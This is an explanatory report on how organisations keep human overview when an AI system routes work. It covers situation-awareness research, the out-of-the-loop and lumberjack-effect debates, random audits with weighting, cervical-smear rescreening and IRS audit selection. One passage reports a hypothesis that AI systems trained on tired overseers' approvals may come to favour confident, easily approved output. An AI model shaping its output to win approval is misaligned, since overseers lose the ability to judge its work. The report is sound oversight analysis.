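# Keeping a Human Overview When AI Allocates the Work: Audits, Reserved Cases, Dashboards, Rotation and Routing Explanations

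## What people stop seeing when a machine allocates the work

Task allocation, or routing, means deciding whether a machine or a person handles each case. An insurer, bank or hospital can leave that decision to the same AI system that does most of the work. The system settles the cases it scores as safe and passes the rest to staff. This saves a great deal of labour, but staff see only the cases the system passes on. After a while, they may no longer know what the operation as a whole is doing, how often the system makes mistakes, or whether anything has changed.

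Organisations can guard against this in several ways. They can check a random sample of the cases the machine handled, or deliberately give people some routine cases. They can publish dashboards and reports on drift, which is a change over time in the incoming cases or in how their features relate to the right answer. They can also rotate reviewers between kinds of work and explain why each case went where it did. These measures all take staff time, and most of the evidence that they work comes from aviation, medicine, airport screening and laboratory studies, where the job differs in important ways from office casework.

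### Routing by confidence score

A model that classifies cases can give each answer a confidence score, a number usually between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. The designers pick a threshold, and cases that score below it go into a queue for a person. The AI system decides and completes the rest, called machine-handled cases, without a person looking at them. When the scores are well calibrated, answers that score 0.95 are right about 95 per cent of the time, so choosing a threshold means choosing how much error to tolerate. Managers may instead set the threshold by staff size, lowering it until the queue is small enough for the people they have.

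An imaginary insurer receives 10,000 claims a day. Its AI system decides 9,500 and sends the 500 hardest to a team of 15 people. Each hard claim takes 12 minutes, so the 500 claims take 6,000 minutes a day, or 400 minutes per person, which is all the working time the team has. The team never sees a routine claim, although one would take a person only 4 minutes.

The score that determines who handles a claim also determines which claims anyone looks at. People see only the low-scoring claims, so mistakes with high scores go straight to the customer, even though those are the mistakes that would show the score itself to be faulty.

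### A statistical loss and a cognitive one

Two different things go missing here, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

The team first loses sight of how often the machine is wrong. Suppose the machine gets 2 per cent of the 9,500 claims it handles each day wrong, making 190 bad decisions that the team never sees. Suppose it also drafts an answer for each of the 500 hard claims sent to the team, and one draft in five is wrong. The team then sees 100 errors a day and could reasonably conclude that the machine is rather poor, although its error rate over all 10,000 claims is 2.9 per cent. If the error rate on the machine-handled claims then doubles to 4 per cent, wrong decisions there rise from 190 to 380 a day, but the team's queue looks the same.

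If *m* is the error rate on machine-handled claims and *h* is the error rate of the machine's drafts on hard ones, the overall rate is 0.95*m* + 0.05*h*. The team observes *h*, but however carefully they estimate it, they can't infer anything about *m* without an assumption about how the two rates are related.

People also never find out whether the machine decided a claim correctly, because nobody has worked out a separate answer to compare with the machine's. Complaints reveal some errors, but they are skewed towards wrongful refusals because customers who were overpaid have no reason to complain. If the insurer then retrains its model on the claims that people decided, it uses only the difficult 5% of claims.

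The second loss is in what the 15 people themselves know about ordinary claims. Someone who decided routine claims for ten years knows what an ordinary burst pipe costs and which garages pad their bills. After two years of seeing only disputed liability and suspected fraud, she knows this less well, and what she does know is two years old. A statistician with a good random sample could repair the first loss completely by estimating *m*, but the team would know no more about ordinary claims than before. Conversely, a team that knows ordinary claims well may still have no idea whether the error rate is 2 per cent or 4, because a difference of that size is hard to notice.

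### Overview

The team could lose its *overview*, which here means people's working knowledge of the whole stream of cases, including the ones they do not handle. It includes knowing what is typical, how often the machine errs, and what is changing.

A person can decide individual cases well and still lack an overview. Each person on the team decides about 33 claims a day, and might decide every one correctly without suspecting that the machine had begun to refuse three times as many storm claims as it did last month, because no single claim shows this. Software reviewers face a similar limit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that neither the AI agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole of a large organisation's code, so the reviewer lacks necessary evidence unless something around them records it. Likewise, if keeping "a human in the loop" only means that a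 person clicks *approve*, that person decides the case in hand but may know nothing about the other 9,999.

The closest established research concept is *situation awareness*, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined for pilots and other operators of fast-moving systems. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) quotes her definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of the situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. For the claims team, the first level is knowing that small water-damage claims have risen by a third this month. The second is understanding that the rise comes from one repair firm's new billing method. The third is expecting the firm's competitors to copy it by spring.

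Each level depends on the one below, and the first is easily lost. Hinss and colleagues describe the crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet in Florida, in which the pilot, the co-pilot and the flight engineer were all busy with a broken light bulb and did not notice that the aircraft was losing height. A team working hard on a queue of 500 difficult claims can similarly fail to notice that something else is going wrong.

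Situation awareness has to be broadened a little to apply to office work. A pilot's situation changes in seconds and is shown on the instruments, while an insurer's changes over weeks and mostly doesn't appear on anyone's screen. "Overview" means situation awareness in this broader sense.

### How to measure it

One of the four main ways researchers measure situation awareness is to stop the task and ask questions. In the best-known version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the experimenter freezes a simulation, blanks the displays and asks questions such as how high the aircraft is, which valve is open or what will happen in the next minute. The answers can be scored as right or wrong. An insurer could do the same by asking the team how many storm claims the machine refused yesterday and what the most common reason was, then comparing their answers with the log.

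They can also make something fail and see who notices, or switch the automation off and see how well and how soon the person does the job alone. These two tests come closer to what an organisation cares about, but their results depend on more than awareness. A person may know exactly what is going on and still take over badly for lack of practice.

The easiest way to measure awareness is to ask people to rate their own, but these ratings are weak evidence because people can't account for what they don't know about. An adjuster who hasn't heard about the jump in storm refusals doesn't know she is missing anything, so she rates herself highly. The less she sees, the fewer reasons she has to lower her rating. A low rating is probably more credible than a high one, because people can notice when they feel lost.

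Some researchers criticize even the objective measures, arguing that scores on awareness tests correlate poorly with performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) rejects this and accuses the critics of choosing evidence selectively and relying on an attack on the concept that other scholars had already answered. The dispute is a good reason to use more than one measure. The Tuesday questions were the wrong ones if the team answers them well but still misses a doubling of errors.

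### Out of the loop

People respond to failures in a process more slowly and less well when a machine has been running it than when they have been running it themselves. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews the evidence for this *out-of-the-loop problem*. An operator in this state may miss a failure or notice it late, and even after noticing it may be unsure whether to step in and what to do.

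In one experiment they describe, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues gave non-pilots a simple flight simulator with three jobs: tracking a target, managing fuel, and monitoring the engine systems for faults. Participants who monitored by hand caught over 70 per cent of the faults. When automation took over the monitoring and participants kept the other two jobs, they caught far fewer of the faults it missed. The drop disappeared when participants had nothing to do but supervise the automation, so the harm came from combining automation with other work. This bears closely on the claims team, which has other work for all of its 400 minutes a day.

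Professionals show the effect as well. Gouraud and colleagues cite studies in which air traffic controllers who passively watched traffic were poor at spotting conflicts between aircraft and slower to answer questions about the traffic. In another study, airline pilots in a simulator thought more about unrelated matters as automation increased. This happened when they were not interacting with the system, and they did not use their spare attention to plan the flight.

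The classic statement of the problem is Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article "Ironies of automation". As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decay, so the operator is least prepared when intervention matters most. This is an argument about how people and machines fit together, and it needs testing. But its logic is hard to fault, because people keep up skill and awareness by doing the work, and automation takes the work away.

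Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, describe how this decay can reinforce itself. Operators who are not regularly engaged in a task lose skill, grow less sensitive to warning signs and become complacent, so they lose track of the situation more often. When they intervene badly, the organisation responds with more automation, which leaves operators even less engaged. The paper's main examples are military. After an investigation into the Patriot missile system, which had fired on friendly aircraft, the US Army admitted that Patriot operators commonly lost awareness of the tracks they were meant to follow.

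Unlike Bainbridge's operator, who sits and watches, the claims team decides cases all day, and routing sends them the difficult ones. Their skill with difficult claims may well hold up or even improve. But they no longer see ordinary claims, so they lose the standard by which they recognise a claim as odd. There is direct evidence of lost skill among doctors and pilots, but it concerns people who stopped doing a task or did it with help, which is similar to the claims team's position but not the same.

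### Does more automation mean less awareness?

If people lose awareness when a machine takes over a task, we would expect them to lose more as it takes over more of the task. Endsley and David Kaber tested this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They split a control task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. Thirty people then worked through simulations that assigned each function to the person, the computer or both, and in which the automation failed several times.

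The results only partly support Bainbridge. As one would expect, automating the implementation helped performance most while everything worked, but hurt recovery when the automation failed. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. But when the computer selected the option, participants reported or showed lower workload and higher situation awareness. Perhaps people who did not have to choose had more attention left for monitoring.

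That last finding should not reassure the insurer, even though its machine also does the selecting. Endsley and Kaber's participants could see the whole process throughout, so they could use the attention freed from choosing to watch it. The claims team cannot see the 9,500 claims, so the attention that the machine frees goes to the hard claims.

One experiment with 30 people settles little in any case. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues restate the conclusion of a 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch, which covered 18 experiments. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when a system does more within a given stage of the work or reaches into later stages. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The researchers found that a higher degree of automation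 leads to worse results when the automation fails, and they call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

Few of the original articles reported effect sizes, so the team worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by outcome, counting conditions as tied when the difference between them was not statistically significant. They computed Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1, and averaged it over the experiments.

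| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The result in the first row is well supported. The last row is the one that matters for overview, but its result is less certain than its fame suggests. Of the 11 experiments, five found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. The average only just passes the usual test of significance (p = 0.049, one-tailed). The measure of awareness also varied. Some experiments asked direct questions, while in others the analysts inferred poor awareness from errors, such as following bad advice. Because the method discards the size of each effect, the tau of −0.29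 measures how consistently awareness fell, not how far.

The meta-analysis also found that the trade-off sharpened when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that spanned this change, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure comes from four experiments at most, because at least two of the six did not measure takeover.

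Still, an AI system that routes claims is well past that line. Tsamados and colleagues reprint a ten-step scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. On its top step, the computer does the whole job if it decides the job should be done, and tells the human only if it decides the human should know. Routing by confidence score comes close to that description, so the lumberjack effect ought to hold there if it holds anywhere.

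### The objection from real work

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that the pattern holds in skilled work at all. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they reexamined the 18 experiments and found that only four had used participants other than students. One of those four used military personnel working outside their own expertise. The four show hardly any trace of the pattern, and the three that measured situation awareness found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the model may predict how students behave on tasks they can learn in a few hours, but see no justification for applying it to a power station.

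The same article already listed results from Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, which, as Wickens and colleagues note, they had not originally planned as a test of the lumberjack model. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) describes how licensed nuclear operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with varying degrees of computer support. Situation awareness *rose* with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

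Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation, but the failure in the simulator was a valve that did not close, and the computer support kept working. The awareness measure tested whether crews knew which plant parameters were important, which a well-trained operator knows anyway, and not what state those parameters were in. There were eight crews per condition, perhaps too few to detect a real difference. The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failure. Jamieson and Skraaning had also discounted the crews' own ratings, which showed more out-of-the-loop trouble at higher degrees of automation.

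The first two complaints seem to me the serious ones, if "me" may stand for any reader with a claims office in mind.

An operator taking over needs to know whether a valve is open, and may not know this even if they know that the valve matters. Self-ratings are weak evidence, but these deserve some belief because they came from professionals admitting to trouble.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues concede that their 18 experiments included little real work, and they call the question open. Later and related studies have not settled it. Tao (2021) tested automated emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found better performance, less mental workload and lower situation awareness, as the lumberjack model predicts. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. studied a complex control environment and found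 that workload fell as automation rose, in both normal and disrupted periods, and that performance differed least from person to person at the highest level of automation.

This dispute matters less for routing, because both sides study people who have the process in front of them and disagree about whether such people stop taking it in. The claims team cannot see what happens in 9,500 claims that never reach it, whether or not the lumberjack effect holds in control rooms. The dispute does affect the remedy, however. If Jamieson and Skraaning are right, skilled staff who get a proper view of the machine's work may keep up their awareness quite well. They may also need to keep making some of the decisions if Wickens and colleagues are right.

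### Does overseeing AI wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that work through many steps with little human direction. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of such systems erodes the critical thinking, vigilance and knowledge of the field that good oversight needs. Overseers then rely on shortcuts and tire of approving things. Because developers may train later systems on those approvals, the systems could come to favour output that tired people readily approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

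Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper with no experiment of its own, and the evidence for its claims varies in strength. The claim that skills decay rests on other researchers' data, including an observational study of doctors who used AI in colonoscopy. Some of that data comes from tasks quite unlike oversight, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The claim that overseers take shortcuts rests on studies of users, including a 2026 study in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that people take shortcuts, but not that they took fewer before they had the agent, which the word "degrades" implies. The claim that overseeing is tedious rests largely on developers' own accounts.

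The training loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop and do not measure how often or how strongly it operates. A similar loop is plausible in the claims office. If the team starts to accept the machine's drafts on hard claims without much thought, and the insurer retrains the model on those decisions, the model will learn to treat those drafts as correct. Its scores will rise, more claims will clear the threshold, and people will see even fewer. This could happen without anyone intending it, but it depends on how the insurer retrains the model.

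They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, often while further steps are already under way. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. They also reply to those who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, arguing that people need the same mental capacities to use explanations that heavy use of agents weakens, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust.

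They are more optimistic about breaks, rotation, audits and planted cases (cases with a known error, used to test whether reviewers catch it). They argue that these measures keep working as the overseer's judgement declines because they don't depend on that judgement in the moment. This is plausible for breaks but only half true for audits, since a person has to recognise the error in an audited case, and an auditor's judgement can decline too.

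### What a minute of attention costs

Every remedy takes time from people who have none to spare, so it helps to express them all in one unit:

staff-time share = cases reviewed × minutes per case ÷ staff minutes available

Suppose the insurer wants people to look at 1 per cent of the machine-handled claims. At 4 minutes each, those 95 claims would take 380 of the team's 6,000 minutes, or 6.3 per cent of staff time. Looking at all 9,500 would take 38,000 minutes, more than six times what the team has, and would need another 95 people. For activities that do not come in cases, such as reading a dashboard, the calculation uses the number of people instead of the number of cases. If each of the 15 spends five minutes a day on the dashboard, that takes 75 minutes, or 1.25 per cent of staff time.

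The formula counts all minutes equally, but a minute from the team's best fraud specialist is worth more than one from a new recruit. It also leaves out the time people lose switching between tasks. The minutes needed per case depend on how thoroughly the reviewer checks the claim. Working it out afresh takes the full 4 minutes. Glancing at the machine's answer and accepting it takes perhaps one, which reduces the share by three quarters but also loses much of the value of the review.

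Even a small share displaces other work, because the hard queue already fills the day. To free the 380 minutes, the insurer must either leave about 32 more hard claims waiting each day or hire a sixteenth person.

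## Random audits of the cases the machine handled

The claims team cannot work out the machine's error rate from its own queue, so someone has to look at claims that never reached the team. A *random audit* is human review of machine-handled cases chosen by chance, each with a known probability of selection. At the imaginary insurer, a program could draw 95 claims at random after the machine has finished the day's 9,500 and pass them to an adjuster, who works out what each decision should have been.

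The files to audit should be drawn at random. An adjuster who opens whichever closed files look odd may learn a good deal, but she can't use them to estimate how common the problems she finds are among all closed files, because nobody knows how likely she was to open any particular one. The draw should also come after the machine has decided, so that no one can give the audited claims special care.

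### Other ways of checking

*Risk-targeted review* sends people the cases that a score or rule marks as likely to be wrong. It finds more errors per hour than a random audit, but only the kinds of errors that the score or rule detects. Rereading every case would remove the selection problem, but the claims team doesn't have nearly enough time.

Complaint handling starts from a known harm and works backwards. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes a careful audit of this kind in Poland's cervical screening programme. The auditors looked for smears that laboratories had reported as normal in women who later developed invasive cancer. They found 613 such smears among about 3 million from 2010 to 2013, and mixed the slides with randomly chosen ones so that the expert reviewers would not know which had preceded a cancer. Such an audit can help explain why laboratories miss abnormalities,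 but it can't establish how often they do because it excludes missed abnormalities that never became cancer.

In the Polish audit, the experts got only 431 of the 613 slides because laboratories refused or were unable to hand over the rest. Missing cases can spoil a random audit because they may be the worst ones. The auditors compared the missing slides with those they received and found little difference. An insurer whose auditors can't find some of the files should make the same comparison.

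Random selection is a poor way to catch errors. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) proves that the share of fraud an inspector finds by random sampling grows only in proportion to the number of transactions inspected. If the machine makes 190 bad decisions a day and the insurer audits 1 per cent of its claims, the sample will contain about two of those decisions. The main reason to audit at random is therefore the estimate it provides.

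### Weighting the sample back to the whole stream

If every claim has the same chance of selection, the share of wrong decisions in the sample estimates the share in the whole stream. If the insurer wants to look harder at large claims, where a mistake costs more, it can split the stream into groups, or strata, and sample each at its own rate.

Say 500 of the 9,500 claims each day are large. The insurer audits 50 of these and 45 of the 9,000 small ones, so a large claim has a 1 in 10 chance of selection and a small one has a 1 in 200 chance. Over 20 days the auditors find 40 errors among 1,000 large claims and 9 among 900 small ones. Dividing 49 errors by 1,900 claims gives an error rate of 2.6 per cent, which is far too high because large claims make up more than half the sample but only about 5 per cent of all claims.

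The remedy is to count each error as many times as the number of claims it stands for:

(40 × 10) + (9 × 200) = 2,200 errors in 190,000 claims, or 1.2 per cent

In general, an error on a claim with selection probability *p* counts 1/*p* times. A wrong decision enters the sample with probability *p*, so on average it counts once. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper, and *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) applies it to tax audits.

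The formula doesn't work when *p* is zero. If reviewers look only at claims above some risk score, weighting cannot recover the errors below it. Very small probabilities also make the estimate unstable. Each sampled error on a small claim adds 200 to the estimate, so one more or one fewer changes the total noticeably.

### What 95 claims a day can reveal

In the simpler design, every claim has a 1 per cent chance of being audited, and the audits take 6.3 per cent of staff time. If the auditors check 1,900 claims over 20 working days and find 19 errors, the estimated error rate is 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. At those rates, the machine gets between 57 and 152 claims wrong each day.

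The width of that interval depends on how many claims the auditors check and hardly at all on how many the machine handles. An insurer ten times the size would also need to audit about 1,900 claims for the same precision, or 0.1 per cent of those its machine handles. It is therefore odd to set an audit quota as a fixed percentage, although regulators do it. Halving the interval would mean auditing four times as many claims, which would take a quarter of all staff time at the smaller insurer.

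The insurer can learn very little from a single day's audit. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, a sample of 95 claims will contain no errors on about 38 days out of 100. More generally, if the true error rate is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After finding no errors in 95 claims, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 3 per cent, which would still allow nearly 300 bad decisions a day.

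New faults are even harder to catch. A software update might, for example, make the machine misread one kind of repair invoice, affecting 0.2 per cent of claims, or 19 a day. The chance that a day's sample of 95 claims includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.998⁹⁵, or 17 per cent.

| Working days of auditing | Claims audited | Upper limit on the error rate if auditors find no errors | Chance that the sample includes the new fault |
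|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 3.2% | 17% |
| 5 | 475 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 10 | 950 | 0.3% | 85% |
| 20 | 1,900 | 0.16% | 98% |

By the tenth day the fault has affected 190 customers, and there is still a 15 per cent chance that no auditor has seen it. Even if one has, a single misread invoice looks like an isolated mistake. Audit results can feed a drift report, but at this sample size they are slow to reveal drift.

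The invoice fault also shows that machine errors cluster by cause. Software that misreads a form tends to misread it every time, whereas a tired adjuster makes scattered mistakes. This helps the insurer in one way, because an auditor who has understood one such error can find the others by searching the log, so one audited claim may lead to hundreds of corrections.

It also means that the interval describes the 20 days the auditors sampled and does not forecast the next 20. If 12 of the 19 errors came from one fault, next month's rate will depend mostly on whether someone fixes that fault, and could easily fall outside 0.6 to 1.6 per cent.

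Auditors can save time by taking claims in batches, say five at a time from the same garage, but this weakens the audit further. Claims from one garage tend to be right or wrong together, so the fifth adds less information than the first. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*b* − 1)*r*, where *b* is the batch size and *r* is the correlation between claims in a batch. With batches of five and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,900 claims give only as much information as about 1,060 claims drawn singly.

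### Errors the auditor does not recognise

All of this assumes that the auditor spots every wrong decision in the sample. *Audit sensitivity* is the share of real errors in the audited cases that the auditor recognises, and if there are no false alarms the correction is simple:

true error rate = observed error rate ÷ audit sensitivity

The machine at the imaginary insurer gets 2 per cent of its claims wrong. If auditors recognise only half of these errors, they will report an error rate of 1 per cent, with an interval that excludes the true rate. Dividing by 0.5, the share of errors they recognise, moves the interval to between 1.2 and 3.2 per cent. Without this correction, a larger sample would only narrow the interval around 1 per cent and make the insurer more confident in the wrong figure.

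False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If *f* is the share of correct decisions that auditors wrongly mark as errors and *s* is their sensitivity, the corrected estimate is (observed rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*). When errors are rare, even a tiny *f* matters. With *s* at 50 per cent and *f* at 0.5 per cent, an observed rate of 1 per cent corresponds to a true rate of about 1 per cent, because the false alarms roughly equal the errors the auditors missed, and about half of the decisions they marked were correct. The insurer can fix this with little extra work by having a second adjuster confirm each supposed error, as there are only 19 a month.

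Sensitivity takes much more work to estimate, because the missed errors are among the nearly 1,900 claims that the auditors passed. The insurer can use planted cases, or give the same claims to two auditors who don't see each other's answers. But if both auditors tend to miss the same errors, their agreement will make them look more accurate than they are.

### Rereading cervical smears

Medical laboratories have dealt with this problem for decades. In cervical screening, a cytotechnologist examines cells on a glass slide and reports whether any are abnormal. Most slides are negative, and an abnormal slide reported as normal (a false negative) may go unnoticed for years. Like the claims the machine settles, negative slides would normally get no second look.

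In the United States, the cytology regulation in the federal *Laboratory Requirements* requires laboratories to review a sample of at least 10 per cent of the cases that cytotechnologists interpret as negative. A supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist must finish rereading those cases before the laboratory reports their results. Laboratories must also use the outcome of the review to set each person's workload, up to a maximum of 100 slides a day.

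The 10 per cent has to include both randomly selected negatives and cases from patients with a higher than average probability of cervical cancer. Combining a random audit with risk-targeted review is reasonable for patients, but it complicates the statistics. To estimate an error rate from its rereading, a laboratory must record how likely each slide was to be chosen and weight the results accordingly.

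The requirement remains in use. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) sets out revisions proposed in August 2026 that would raise the state's daily limit for gynaecological slides from 80 to 100 but keep its own requirement to re-examine 10 per cent of negatives.

Laboratories and manufacturers soon asked whether they could choose the 10 per cent better. NeoPath's AutoPap machine scored each slide for how likely it was to be abnormal, and people then reread the slides with the highest scores. In *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials*, Patten, Lee and colleagues (1997) compared the machine's choice with a random one by having cytotechnologists at six centres reread 14,914 cases. The top-scoring 10 per cent contained false negatives at three to five times the rate of a random 10 per cent.

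It held 35 per cent of all the false negatives the trial found, and 52 per cent of those with more definite abnormalities. A random tenth would hold about 10 per cent of either. Patten worked for NeoPath, which is a reason for some caution, but it is hard to explain an effect this large that way.

Evidence from routine use is weaker. *Improved quality-control detection of false-negative Pap smears* (Marshall, 1999) describes six months in which a laboratory used AutoPap scores and patient risk to select slides for rereading. The laboratory found 2.3 times as many missed slides with minor, uncertain abnormalities as it had the year before, when it used random and high-risk selection. It also found 2.8 times as many with low-grade lesions and 5.6 times as many with high-grade ones. Staff reread 25 per cent of negative slides (7,965 of 31,240) in those six months. Marshall adjusted for differences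 in volume, but if that adjustment did not cover the extra rereading, the rereading could explain much of the gain in the milder categories.

*Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, describes how laboratories there instead gave every negative or inadequate slide a second look of about 60 seconds. Specialists had proposed this in 1995 as an alternative to rereading 10 per cent of them at normal speed. By 1999 all the Welsh laboratories and 96 per cent of the English ones had adopted some version of it.

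Arbyn and Schenck, in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, pooled 14 studies of rapid reviewing and compared them with seven datasets on full rereading. Full rereading finds more per slide, but rapidly reviewing all negative slides would find 4.7 times as many additional positives, and 7.9 times as many high-grade lesions, as fully rereading only 10 per cent of them. They conclude that rapid reviewing is more effective and, even more clearly, more cost-effective.

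The claim about effectiveness is convincing, but the one about staff time depends on how long the quick look takes. Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues (2008), in *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses*, timed it at a public laboratory in São Paulo. The nominal 60-second look took between 1 minute 45 seconds and 4 minutes 15 seconds for a conventional smear, including recording the result and changing the slide. They put full screening at 6 to 7 minutes. For 1,000 negative slides, fully rereading 100 takes about 650 minutes, while a quick look at all 1,000 takes between 1,750 and 4,250 minutes. If the two timings are comparable, the quick method finds more per minute of staff time only when it averages less than about three minutes a slide.

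Utagawa and colleagues also preferred the quick method, because it found more abnormal slides. A quick look at all 3,067 negative slides found 77 abnormal ones, including 5 high-grade lesions. A full rereading of 370 randomly chosen slides found 22, including 4 high-grade lesions. At that rate, the full set would contain about 180 abnormal slides, with a range of roughly 115 to 275. The quick look therefore probably missed more than half of them, which we can estimate only because of the random sample. The same calculation gives 33 high-grade lesions, compared with the 5 that the quick look found, but a count of 4 is so small that the true figure could be anywhere from 9 to 85.

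Even the full rereading misses abnormal slides. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, used 25,124 slides from an AutoPap trial to measure how many. People doing routine rescreening caught 11 abnormal slides and missed 73 per cent of those they rescreened, more than three times the original screeners' miss rate. When AutoPap did the rescreening, it caught 80 and missed 34 per cent.

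Renshaw and colleagues conclude that a laboratory can't calculate its error rate from routine rescreening. If an audit's sensitivity were 27 per cent, the observed rate would have to be multiplied by 3.7, so the insurer's 1 per cent would become 3.7 per cent. But in ordinary practice a laboratory can't make that correction, because it has no way to measure the sensitivity. Even the trial's figure is rough, since 11 catches at 27 per cent imply only about 41 abnormal slides among those reread. With so few, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 42 per cent, and the multiplier from about 2.4 to 6.

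Published error rates for laboratories also depend on how they are calculated. A review from the CDC, the US public health agency, found figures from under 1 per cent to 93 per cent, partly because some studies divided the number of missed slides by all negative slides, while a true false-negative rate divides it by all abnormal slides. The insurer could make the same mistake. If 300 of the claims the machine handles each day should be refused and it pays 95 of them, it has wrongly paid 1 per cent of the claims it handles but missed 32 per cent of those it should have refused.

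The laboratory figure of 27 per cent is a reason to measure audit sensitivity, but a poor estimate of what it will be when a machine handles the cases first. In a laboratory, a person rereads what another person has passed, so the remaining errors are ones that people find hard to see. An AI system may make mistakes that an experienced adjuster recognises at once, and audit sensitivity could then be much higher. It could also be low if the auditor sees the machine's answer first and goes along with it.

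AutoPap's advantage may not carry over either. AutoPap checked decisions that people had made, whereas an insurer that chooses claims for review by the AI system's own confidence score would be using the system to check itself. Reviewers would see claims just above the threshold and never the mistakes the system made with high confidence. To get the benefit the laboratories got, the insurer would need a separate model that makes different errors.

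It also could not copy the British solution. The machine does far more work than the remaining staff, so spending one minute on each of 9,500 claims would take 158 per cent of the team's time.

### Correcting the model that picks the targets

Organisations that investigate suspicious cases usually learn only from the ones they investigate. As a result, an insurer that always investigates the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud may never learn what predicts fraud, however many claims it investigates (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025, *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*).

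If a model rates new policies and cash settlements as suspicious, and investigators therefore see only claims with both features, they will find plenty of fraud but can't tell which feature is responsible. They will also miss any new kind of fraud that has neither feature. Revelas and colleagues prove that the usual formula for updating the model remains correct under such selection, provided that the choice of claims depends only on past data. But the selected claims are too alike for the model to learn much from them.

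They propose selecting claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. A claim rated at 20 per cent is ten times as likely to be selected as one rated at 2 per cent, but any claim rated above zero can be selected. In their simulations, this method learned the right parameters, while always selecting the highest-rated claims could fail to do so. The general conditions under which the method works remain a conjecture, and the simulations assume that a fairly simple equation describes fraud.

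The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has done something similar in practice. Henderson and colleagues describe two kinds of IRS audit. Operational audits target returns that look wrong. Research audits take a stratified random sample, for years about 15,000 returns, and check each one almost line by line. The IRS uses the research audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. It also uses them, rather than the operational audits, to train a scoring formula that helps choose which returns get an operational audit.

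But a separate review by GAO, the US Government Accountability Office, found that the IRS judged another of its targeting systems, the Dependent Database, mainly by the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without changing the tax due. Some of the system's risk scores dated from 2001. The no-change rate covers only the returns the system selects, so it can look good even while the system overlooks whole categories of returns.

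Henderson and colleagues used the research audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing which returns to audit. They treated the audited returns as the whole population, because the true underpayment was known for each. Each year, a simulated agency picked 600 returns and then estimated the average underpayment across the population. One of their methods, adaptive bin sampling, sorts returns into bins by predicted underpayment. It picks more from the high bins but gives every return some chance of selection, which the Horvitz–Thompson weights require.

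| How the simulated agency chose | Underpaid tax found | Audits with no real change | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7m | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6m | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predicted, with a tenth at random | $41.3m | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5m | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |

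Choosing every audit at random gave up 71 per cent of the revenue. Choosing a tenth at random gave up about 5 per cent, a difference within the margin of error, and cut the bias from 16.4 to 6.1 per cent. Random audits also burden taxpayers, and more than half of them changed almost nothing. An insurer rechecking its own files doesn't impose that burden, since the customer doesn't need to hear about it.

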